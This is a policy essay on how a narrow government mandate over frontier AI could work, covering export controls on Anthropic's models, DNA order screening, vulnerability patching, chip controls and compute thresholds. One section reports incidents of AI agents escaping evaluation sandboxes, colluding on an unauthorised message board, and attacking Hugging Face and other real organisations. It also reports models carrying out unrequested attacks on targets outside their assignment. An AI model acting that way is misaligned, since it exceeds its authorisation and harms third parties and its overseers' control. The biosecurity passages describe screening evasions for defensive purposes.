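The Commerce Department relied on export law, which Congress designed for goods and technical information that leave the country. Officials can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter, with no public rule-making. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

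The legal dispute turns on what Anthropic would be exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities, and each would produce a different mandate.

The first is the model's parameters, which fit export law best because they are the technology itself. Under the "deemed export" rule, American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable 5's parameters never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would not affect customers. It would mainly affect the company's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards.

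The second is dangerous output, such as instructions for building an attack tool. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, and a model's answer might qualify. This would be the narrowest of the three because it depends on what the model produces. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the order named the two models rather than particular outputs.

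The third is any use of the running model, which is how Anthropic understood the order. The department's case looks weakest here. Regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and a customer who types a question and reads the reply never sees the model's parameters or code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it. The military intelligence provision the department cited also covers only some countries, while the order applied to all foreigners.

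The government's best reply is that access can amount to a transfer, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of this. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, yet the rules expressly exclude finished programs from the definition of a deemed export. If reconstructing source code this way doesn't count as transferring the technology, copying a model through its answers probably shouldn't either.

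Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the order a week later. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as extending laws on the transfer of technology to its mere use. Export law also gave officials control over who used the model but almost none over what they used it for, which is of more practical importance to a drafter. The order barred foreigners from using Fable 5 even to translate a poem, but would have let Americans use it to find software flaws if Anthropic had known how to admit only Americans.

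### A narrow worry, or a crude tool

The episode can be read as a small case of a narrow mandate collapsing into a broad one. Officials were concerned about one way to bypass one set of safeguards, and within hours that concern had led to the halt of a general-purpose product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company argued that applying the same standard to every frontier developer would essentially halt new releases, because every model has narrow bypasses.

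The other reading is that officials used a crude tool because they had no better one. Rasser argues that the United States lacks both a trusted way to evaluate such a claim and proportionate remedies when the claim proves right. Just Security similarly suggests that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option except private, one-off orders. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the department under George W. Bush, said on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of ad hoc policymaking, CyberScoop reports.

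A grudge may also have motivated the June order. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March, after the company sought limits on military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, who could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme hawkishness about national security. He also quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher less sympathetic to the company, who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition.

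The crude legal tool explains the shutdown better than a political grudge does, mainly because the dispute ended with a better classifier, which affected one kind of request. A custodian could have reached the same result without the shutdown if it had the power to order that fix and to make Anthropic send all requests about software flaws to Opus 4.8 until the fix was ready. Fable 5 could already reroute requests this way. If Sacks is right that the company refused to act, the order would have needed a penalty to enforce it, but it still wouldn't have needed to restrict unrelated uses such as translation. A political grudge could explain why officials moved so fast against Anthropic, but it could only have led to a full shutdown because the law gave them an all-or-nothing power.

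The custodian would also need a way to tell a serious bypass from a trivial one. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that scores a bypass on four things:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it.

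A drafter could attach a different remedy to each level of severity. A minor bypass might require only notice to the custodian, a narrow but harmful one might require a fix by a deadline, and a universal one might require suspension of the affected subject. Suspending a whole model would then require evidence that its developer could not block the subject separately. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first two criteria. The scale would apply to the same companies that are writing it, so a custodian should set the levels itself.

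Scoring the first criterion, how far a bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, requires knowing what other models can do. The four members of Congress asked for that comparison. Even to respond narrowly to one company's problem, a custodian therefore needs a right to test every comparable model. That right would allow inspection of the frontier as a whole but would not include a power to stop it.

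Since June, export-control letters have had a second use, as a way to press companies into following a voluntary procedure. An executive order of 2 June set up the procedure, in which companies show the government new models before release. Kessler, who runs export controls, told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow it. He also confirmed that such letters don't require sign-off from the other departments that review export licences. His statement makes the procedure much less voluntary. The powers under any law could widen in this way without a change to its text. The widening would show in the orders, if they named whole models instead of uses or gave no reason that another developer could learn from.

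### Stolen and published models

Release controls restrict only people who use the model through its developer. The safety classifiers are separate programs on the company's servers, so they would not restrict a thief who copied the parameters. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same parameters, stealing the public version would give the thief the restricted one. The thief could then remove any remaining refusals by fine-tuning the model.

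Anthropic concedes in the system card that a sophisticated, well-funded state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unguarded biological capabilities, for example by stealing the parameters. It adds that it doesn't currently think such states are prioritising the attempt. Release controls for biology therefore depend on the company's computer security, and a mandate that covered release controls but not security would leave the easier route open to the most dangerous users.

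Users can run an open-weight model without its classifier, and they don't have to steal anything to do so. The UK institute estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months. If the gap stays that size, restricting a hacking capability to vetted defenders gives them about half a year to find and repair flaws before attackers get an equally good model. That time is valuable, particularly for the companies that run power grids and banks, but a custodian would have to plan for when it runs out.

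### Models that nobody has released

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, did not involve a model release. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of hacking ability when its AI agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

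METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.

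None of the safeguards on a public release would have applied here. There was no customer to vet, and no outsider had sent a harmful request for a classifier to catch. A company could also run its classifiers on internal work, but it has to turn off the ones that block hacking to measure how well a model hacks, so the most dangerous tests have the fewest safeguards. Anthropic had incidents similar to OpenAI's. Later in July, it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

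More capable models may do this more often. The UK institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the model completed an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation may not predict how often this would happen in real work, but it shows that a model can carry out an attack its user never intended.

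Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models. Restrictions at release also miss automated AI research, which companies do with unreleased models. A mandate could cover internal uses without giving the custodian custody of the models. The custodian could set standards for isolating a model during dangerous tests and inspect whether developers meet them, much as inspectors check a laboratory that handles listed pathogens.

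Two bills in Congress take a different approach. The AI Kill Switch Act, as Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes it, would require frontier companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their advanced models in an emergency. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. Both would apply to internal models as well as released ones if the final texts define "model" broadly enough. The reporting duty requires only notification, but a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that the agents were its own.

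## Guarding physical steps instead of models

Safety classifiers and lists of approved customers don't stop someone from misusing a model they have stolen or downloaded. A custodian could avoid this problem by leaving models unrestricted and guarding something scarce that an attacker still needs after getting a model's help. If this works, the fourth premise of the argument for collapse is false, and developers can train any model they want.

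Serious attacks must depend on the guarded step, and a person checking it must be able to tell a dangerous use from an ordinary one.

| Capability | Scarce step | Who controls it | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological design | Synthetic DNA | DNA suppliers and makers of DNA-printing machines | A supplier that doesn't check, or an unlocked machine |
| Hacking | A target with an unrepaired flaw | Software makers and the organisations that use their products | Any flaw that nobody has fixed yet |
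| Automated AI research | Advanced chips | A few chip companies and cloud providers | A purchase that looks like ordinary business |
| Mass persuasion | An audience | Social media, phone and advertising companies | Accounts that look like ordinary people's |

### How suppliers check a DNA order

Someone with a virus's genome on a laptop still has to turn it into physical DNA, usually by ordering it from a company that synthesizes DNA. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that campaigns for compulsory screening of DNA orders, makes a detailed case for guarding this step in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). IFP and its research partners compared more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. An order for pipettes identifies only the buyer, but a DNA order also shows what they are making.

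In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how companies like his, which make DNA to order, screen orders. The supplier compares the order with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the order contains one, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make it.

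According to *Beyond sequence similarity*, the usual software looks for the best match. If a stretch of an order matches a listed virus on 96 percent of its letters and a harmless relative on 91 percent, the software flags the order. If the figures were reversed, the software would clear the order.

This method raises many false alarms, partly because even dangerous organisms have plenty of harmless genes. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a check of BLAST, the leading comparison program, in which an average of 34 percent of results wrongly pointed to a pathogen or toxin of concern. Somebody then has to investigate, and checking a customer means looking through publications, institutional ties and sanctions lists. In a study that IFP cites, this cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least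 as accurate.

Suppliers have not always done these checks well. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* cites a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped to a fictitious organisation with no laboratory, filling orders they should have questioned. The 36 included 12 of the 13 tested suppliers that belonged to the industry's own screening consortium. IFP notes that people in the field disputed the method of a 2025 test of this kind, but that several unpublished tests supported its general conclusion.

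### How many suppliers have to screen

IFP argues that one careless supplier doesn't undo the work of all the others, provided that an attacker can't tell who is careless. Suppose four in five suppliers screen orders, and those that do catch nine in ten dangerous ones. An attacker who picks a supplier blindly will fail 72 percent of the time, and the police may learn his name. If he knows which suppliers don't screen, he can order from one of them and succeed every time.

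Using a model of an attacker's choices, IFP estimates that raising screening coverage from 10 to 20 percent of suppliers achieves almost nothing, that the benefit grows quickly above 50 or 60 percent, and that 80 percent appears to be a reasonable target. These thresholds depend on assumptions about how easily attackers give up, so they are more a rough guide to how the benefit grows with coverage than a measurement. IFP thinks voluntary screening hasn't produced enough coverage.

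The target is hard to reach because suppliers are spread across countries. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, with 25 percent in the United States, 33 percent in China and 11 percent in the EU. Perfectly enforced laws in the United States and the EU would cover 36 percent of suppliers. Adding China would bring the total to 69 percent, near the bottom of the range where IFP expects screening to work well. Suppliers elsewhere that screen voluntarily would raise the total.

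An attacker needs only one seller, so the number of companies matters more than their sales. An American law would therefore be less powerful than the country's 55 percent share of the world market, reported in AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), suggests. There are also many more sellers than IFP's figure suggests. A map of the industry described by Longterm Wiki has more than 700 companies in 81 countries, because it includes resellers and the makers of DNA-printing machines.

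### Proteins redesigned by AI

Comparing an order with known sequences works less well when the dangerous sequence doesn't closely resemble a known one. AI tools can design a protein with a different sequence but a similar shape, which might still do the same job. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four screening tools would detect such designs. The team generated about 76,000 designs from 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

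The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. One tool missed more than 75 percent of them, and eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that in the worst case every redesign of the toxin ricin got through. The makers then repaired the tools. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, put average detection after the repair at 97 percent.

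These figures don't measure the size of the improvement, because the 97 percent is an average across tools and counts only the designs that a computer rated most likely to work. The test also couldn't show how many designs would have been harmful. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that today's design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to evade the repaired software while keeping the protein functional.

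In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, the same team (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) asked whether screening would fail if a customer ordered a redesigned gene in pieces. Two of the four repaired tools still worked well on pieces of about 50 letters without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many pieces and one raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. Several members of the team work for companies that make screening software or sell DNA, which gave them access to the tools but also an interest in the result.

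They expect sequence comparison to become less effective as design tools improve, and eventually to fail. Software that predicts what a sequence does, even if it doesn't resemble a known one, could replace comparison, but none is ready for use. The list would then have to switch from names to functions, as the American rules on pathogen research already have.

### The law in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 DNA screening framework, 15 months after the deadline set by an executive order. The new policy applies to people and organisations that receive federal funding for life-science research. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that they will have to buy any synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must check its customers, screen orders of 50 letters or more with software that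 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The 2024 framework had set the minimum length for screening at 200 letters, with a reduction planned for October 2026, according to the Center for Health Security.

An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

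Its main weakness is that it reaches buyers through their grants. The person who worries biosecurity officials most, one with no laboratory and no grant, can still buy from a supplier that serves only private customers and doesn't screen. Certification may even help him, because grant holders need to know which suppliers are certified, and IFP warns that a public list of suppliers that screen also shows which ones to try instead.

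*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, includes further objections. Kevin Esvelt of MIT supports the policy but thinks a determined attacker could split an order into pieces shorter than the 50-letter limit. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall, the biosecurity specialist who criticised the new research rules, points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it synthesised from scratch.

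Congress could extend the duty to all gene-synthesis companies. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a January 2026 bill that would direct the Commerce Department to make them screen orders and customers. The House has a similar bill, and NTI wants Congress to combine the two in early 2027. Gammack supports the Senate bill because a company that skips screening can currently win the sale. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed an open letter supporting compulsory screening. Screening would cost their companies little because another industry would do the work.

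Europe is behind on mandatory screening. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), the European Commission included screening in a biotechnology bill, but the European Parliament and the member states must approve the bill before it binds any supplier. IFP reports that Britain's 2025 Biological Security Strategy made compulsory screening a priority, but said in June 2026 that no government had yet put such a mandate into effect. IFP also cites research by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimating that British society would gain £3.50 for each £1 it spent on screening.

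American screening rules may spread abroad even if other countries don't pass their own laws. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects foreign suppliers to screen so that they can keep selling to Americans. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had already adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

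### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA, so no supplier sees an order. Today's machines work best for short pieces. One manufacturer, DNA Script, advertises that its machine can make single strands within hours, and has signed distributors for Latin America, South Korea and Japan.

The November policy treats the synthesiser itself as a supplier. A new machine must refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for working offline. This is a strong control because it stays with the machine wherever the owner takes it. But Gronvall notes that it doesn't apply to the many machines already in use. The policy encourages, but doesn't require, manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins. IFP, which counts secure machines as part of its target, says that nobody works full-time on securing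 them.

### What screening would let an AI mandate leave out

DNA screening works the same way whether a design came from a frontier chatbot, a stolen model or a textbook. It also covers designs from small biological models such as Evo 2, which most compute thresholds would miss. No other control on biology covers as wide a range of sources or interferes less with how anyone trains a model.

If most suppliers screened orders well, a custodian could also accept a narrower safety margin with its models. Anthropic's classifiers stop most biology requests, including a gene therapist's, from reaching its best public model, partly because the company can't count on anyone to stop a dangerous order later. Relaxing now would be a mistake, because the screening policy won't take full effect until October 2027 and doesn't cover private buyers.

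The screening duty can widen too, but the burden would fall on biologists instead of AI companies. NIST will maintain both the list of sequences and the algorithm for identifying new ones, so it can widen the duty without a new law. Two signs of widening would be a growing share of flagged orders that turn out to be harmless and investigators using the eight years of customer records for purposes unrelated to pathogens. Hopkins also identifies a risk of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to keep out small ones, though AEI thinks cheap software and a fragmented market make this unlikely.

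### Repairing the targets of hackers

A hacker doesn't need to order physical materials, and computers and internet connections are easy to get. But an attack does require a weakness in the target, so the nearest equivalent to DNA screening is to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them.

Project Glasswing tries to do this by giving Anthropic's strongest hacking model to defenders first. The US government added its own programme in an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order told the Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse with companies within 30 days, together with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency. The clearinghouse is meant to stop organisations from duplicating one another's searches for flaws, confirm the flaws they find, decide which to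 fix first and distribute the patches. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

Each programme is better judged by how many exposed systems run the repaired version after a given time than by how many flaws it finds. A bug report protects nobody until a programmer has written a patch and users have installed it. The order doesn't require the clearinghouse to publish any figures, so a drafter who wants to rely on patching should add a duty to publish this one.

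The delay can easily use up the whole advantage. Suppose 20,000 utilities run a program with a serious flaw, and half of those still exposed install the patch each month. After four months 1,250 are still exposed, and after seven months about 160. By AISI's estimate, an equally capable open-weight model would appear between those two dates, while attackers still had plenty of targets. Actual delays vary widely. A browser can update itself overnight, while a power station may have to shut down a turbine to replace its control software, and some old equipment has no manufacturer left to write a patch.

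Releasing a patch also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the old program with the new one. Models that write exploits overnight leave the slower half of users less time to install the patch.

Patching is narrow because it takes nothing away from anyone. The June order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, but that sentence limits only that section. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to impose a licence on Anthropic. Patching also depends on release controls. Defenders get a head start only if somebody keeps the best hacking models from everyone else for a while, so a custodian must still decide who may use which model.

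The clearinghouse could itself become dangerous. Its central list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws would be valuable to any attacker who stole it. The NSA, which helps run the clearinghouse, also spies on foreign networks, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a flaw secret. A law could require the clearinghouse to tell the software's maker about each flaw within a fixed number of days.

### Guarding chips

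Automated AI research does have a scarce physical input, advanced chips. A handful of companies design them, and even fewer can manufacture them. They are expensive and use a lot of electricity. By the first condition, chips are an even better place for a control than DNA.

They do much worse on the second. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, Anthropic's proposed threshold, would then take about 3,200 chips for 90 days. If each copy of an AI research agent needs eight chips, the same chips could run 400 copies. The chips could also answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. The chip order would look the same in every case, whereas a DNA order shows what the customer wants to make.

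A custodian that controlled the sale of chips could therefore hold back AI research only by deciding who may buy large numbers of them. Every frontier developer needs large numbers, so the custodian would in effect be licensing all frontier training. The mandate would no longer be narrow, even if its text never mentioned training.

To keep the mandate narrow, the custodian would need to see how buyers use their chips after the sale, perhaps through monitoring built into the chips. But the custodian would then be inspecting what the models do, which guarding a physical step was supposed to make unnecessary.

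A weaker rule would avoid most of this. Chip makers and cloud companies could tell the custodian who controls more than a certain number of chips, much as DNA suppliers keep records of their customers. The custodian would have no power to block a sale, but it would learn where frontier training and large-scale AI research could happen, and could direct its inspections there. Lowering the reporting threshold enough to cover universities and hospitals would be a sign that the mandate was widening, as would requiring buyers to describe the models they plan to build.

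Even strict control of sales would act slowly, because companies already own enormous numbers of chips and could move them from serving customers to research. METR found that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's recent speedup, which also suggests that a company can accelerate its research with much the same hardware. A limit on chips might still cap that acceleration, because experiments need computing power however clever the researcher is.

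### Accounts and audiences

A persuasive model can do harm only when people read what it writes. In the experiments on political persuasion, the researchers recruited the participants, but a real campaign has to find its own audience, usually through social media, messaging services or advertising. The companies that run these services can limit how many accounts one person opens, slow down accounts that send thousands of messages, and require political advertisers to identify themselves.

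Such checks are based on behaviour, so they apply whether a campaign uses a small open-weight model or a frontier one. But they work best against crude operations. A thousand new accounts that post the same sentence are easy to spot, but a model can give each account its own history, interests and style. A campaign can also pay real people to post text written by a model.

Social media platforms would also fail to notice if an AI company tuned its chatbot to favour one party. The company already has an audience in the chatbot's users, so it wouldn't need fake accounts. Catching this would require testing the model that the public uses, which again means inspection.

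A stricter check at the platforms would verify the identity of everyone who posts. This would leave AI training unrestricted and stop some covert campaigns, but the custodian would be supervising public speech, including speech by people who have never used a language model. Dissidents and whistleblowers would lose the protection of anonymity. A mandate meant to restrict a few AI capabilities would become broader than one that licensed every frontier model, so a drafter should leave these checks to the platforms and to election law.

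## Deciding which models the mandate covers

Even with good DNA screening and fast patching, a custodian would need to inspect some models, especially for hacking and AI research, and the law has to specify which ones. Drafters have selected models either by how much computation the developer used to train them or by how well the finished model does something dangerous. The European Union, California and New York use computation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 relies on a test of hacking ability.

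### Why regulators count computation

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives several other reasons for using it, including that it is easy to calculate and that a cloud company can check it from its own records without seeing the developer's code or data. One Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs at most about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 53,000 of them running at full speed for a week, which a cloud company would notice.

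Compute is also a rough guide to risk. Models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, and models with fewer errors tend to be more capable. A developer who cut compute to stay below a threshold would normally have a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a threshold also exempts most small developers.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties began in August 2025 |
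| President Biden's Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Federal AI Diffusion Rule on exports | 10²⁶ | The Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶, plus $100 million in computing costs | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 |

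The American figure remains in state law, although both federal rules that used it are gone. California's SB 53 also considers revenue, applying its fullest duties only to developers that make more than $500 million a year.

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The EU's AI Office can raise or lower the threshold.

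### How many models a fixed threshold covers

Training runs keep growing, so a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. They projected that the total computing power companies use for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40 percent of it would go into training models for release, and 30 percent from 2027. They then divided that share among large and small models in roughly the proportions of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one accounted for about 90 percent of training compute.

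| | Released models, April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (90% range) | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 103 to 306 | 165 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 45 to 148 | 81 |

If the counts grew steadily from their 2025 levels to the median forecasts for 2028, they would reach about 65 and 11 models at the end of 2026. A regulator could compare those figures with a current count instead of waiting until 2028, but that count would be partly guesswork because companies often don't publish their training compute.

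The medians may well be too low. Kumar and Manning worked from a database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones, and they counted only models that developers had released. On the other hand, some of the models will be available only in China or other places where neither European nor American rules apply.

If the median forecast is right, a law that covered about 30 models in 2025 will cover more than five times as many by the end of 2028, with no change to its wording. This kind of widening is easy to overlook because nobody has to vote for it.

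### How a dangerous model slips below the threshold

Training runs are growing, but developers are also learning to train equally good models with less computation. Suppose the first model capable of dangerous hacking takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer three years later needs 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to match it. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the developer needs 10²⁶ ÷ 6³, or about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

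The computation needed to train a model with this capability would fall below the EU's threshold after about two years at the slower rate and about fifteen months at the faster one. After three years at the faster rate, it would be less than Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B, the small open-weight model from the persuasion experiments. The true rate is uncertain, and AI systems that help with AI research could raise it.

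A regulator can move the threshold, but neither raising nor lowering it solves the problem. Suppose the dangerous model was the largest at the time, the largest training run grows fourfold a year, and efficiency improves at the slower rate. Three years later, the largest run uses 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows four possible thresholds at that point.

| Choice | Threshold (FLOP) | How many times larger the biggest run is | How many times less computation the dangerous capability needs |
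|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 10²⁶ | 64 | 27 |
| Raise it tenfold | 10²⁷ | 6.4 | 270 |
| Set it at a tenth of the largest run | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 10 | 173 |
| Lower it to follow the capability | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,728 | 1 |

The unchanged threshold covers models 64 times smaller than the largest, which by then would include many ordinary commercial products, yet it misses a dangerous model that used a twenty-seventh of the threshold's computation. Raising the threshold would exempt the ordinary products but miss more of the dangerous models. Lowering it to 3.7 × 10²⁴ would include the dangerous ones, but it would also cover every model above the EU's threshold and some below it.

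A threshold set relative to the largest training run at least covers a fairly steady number of models. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35. An agency could plan its staffing around that. But such a threshold always covers frontier models, even if none of them can do anything on the mandate's list. If the law required a licence for every model above the threshold, the mandate would not be narrow even on the day it passed.

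The relative threshold also fails to cover models that reach the same capability later with less computation. In the example, the computation used in the largest run grows fourfold a year while the computation needed for the capability falls to a third, so the ratio between them grows twelvefold a year. A new dangerous model could therefore need less than a tenth of the largest run's computation after about 11 months, or after about 9 months at the faster rate.

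Open-weight models may catch up sooner than that, since the UK AI Security Institute puts their lag in hacking at four to seven months. The first open-weight model to catch up would probably still be above the relative threshold, so a custodian could test it before anyone downloaded it. Smaller models with the same skill would follow within the year, but the threshold would not cover them.

### What the count leaves out

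Training compute no longer predicts a model's ability as well as it did when the EU drafted its law, so updating the compute threshold is not enough. Epoch AI explains why compute has become a weaker predictor in a joint article with policy writers from Google DeepMind, a company that such laws cover.

One reason is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. It adds far more ability per unit of computation than further training on text. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a graduate-level science test and 50 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1, which the company probably built from GPT-4o, scored 77 and 95 percent on the same tests. The additional training for o1 probably took less than a tenth of the computation used in GPT-4o's initial training. Part of the gain came from letting o1 use more computation while it answered,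 which a count of training compute does not include.

Another reason is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability and needed only 3 percent of the computation. Existing rules typically count only the small model's own training. A developer can also improve a finished model without further training by connecting it to tools. Anthropic did this with Claude Code, which gives its models access to a programmer's files and software.

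Even the computation that a law intends to count can be hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a developer should count a training run twice if it fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy. They also ask how to count a model that keeps learning after its release, since all its use might then be training. If states answered differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in another. Companies would also have a reason to choose whichever accounting method keeps their models just below the threshold.

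The EU counts later training stages and the generation of artificial training data toward its compute threshold, which is harder to administer than counting only the initial training run but safer. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the initial run in 2024, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total and other companies repeat it many times on the same model. By mid-2025, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent, as Ball and Ramakrishnan report, and Epoch AI thought reasoning training could soon take up most of the total. If a law counted only the initial run today, a developer could move work to a later stage and stay below the threshold without making the model less capable.

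### The threshold as a first filter

These faults matter less if little depends on the threshold. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk. They recommend it only as a first filter, to identify models that should be reported to a regulator and tested. The test results would then determine which safeguards the developer needs. If a law imposes precautions from the start, the regulator should be able to lift them when they prove unnecessary.

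Under this arrangement, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to notify the custodian and have the model tested. The custodian is notified of every frontier model and can inspect it, but licensing depends on what a model can do. Epoch AI also thinks frontier capabilities will probably keep appearing first in the models trained with the most compute, so the threshold should still catch new dangers, even if it misses models that reproduce old ones with less compute.

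A training compute threshold meant to filter which models get tested can become the basis for stronger restrictions if legislators keep attaching duties to it. A drafter can guard against this by stating in the law that training compute alone may trigger only notice and testing. The mandate would have widened if a new rule required a developer to delay or restrict a model above the threshold whatever its test results.

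### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of the counting by regulating the companies that develop frontier AI. The law might cover a company once its annual spending on AI research, or on computing, passes a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. Dean Ball, who also opposes a single licensing body for AI, co-wrote the proposal shortly before he joined the White House science office.

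Regulating companies rather than individual models handles small but capable models well. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding but would almost certainly have been exempt from California's SB 1047. A law that covered OpenAI as a company would have covered o1-mini automatically. Such a law could also cover models that a company uses only internally, where most automated AI research takes place. And it could address risks that aren't tied to any one model, such as an employee who sabotages a safety system or sells a secret training method.

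A company does much more than develop dangerous capabilities. If the law gives an agency authority over a whole company, it must separately limit what the agency may ask about, or the narrow list of capabilities will do little to restrict the agency. Spending is also an imperfect guide to who is at the frontier. A bank that pays to run other companies' models might spend as much on computing as a small developer does. A spending threshold would also miss a university group with a dangerous biological model, or someone who fine-tunes a downloaded one at home. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave such specialised models to other rules.

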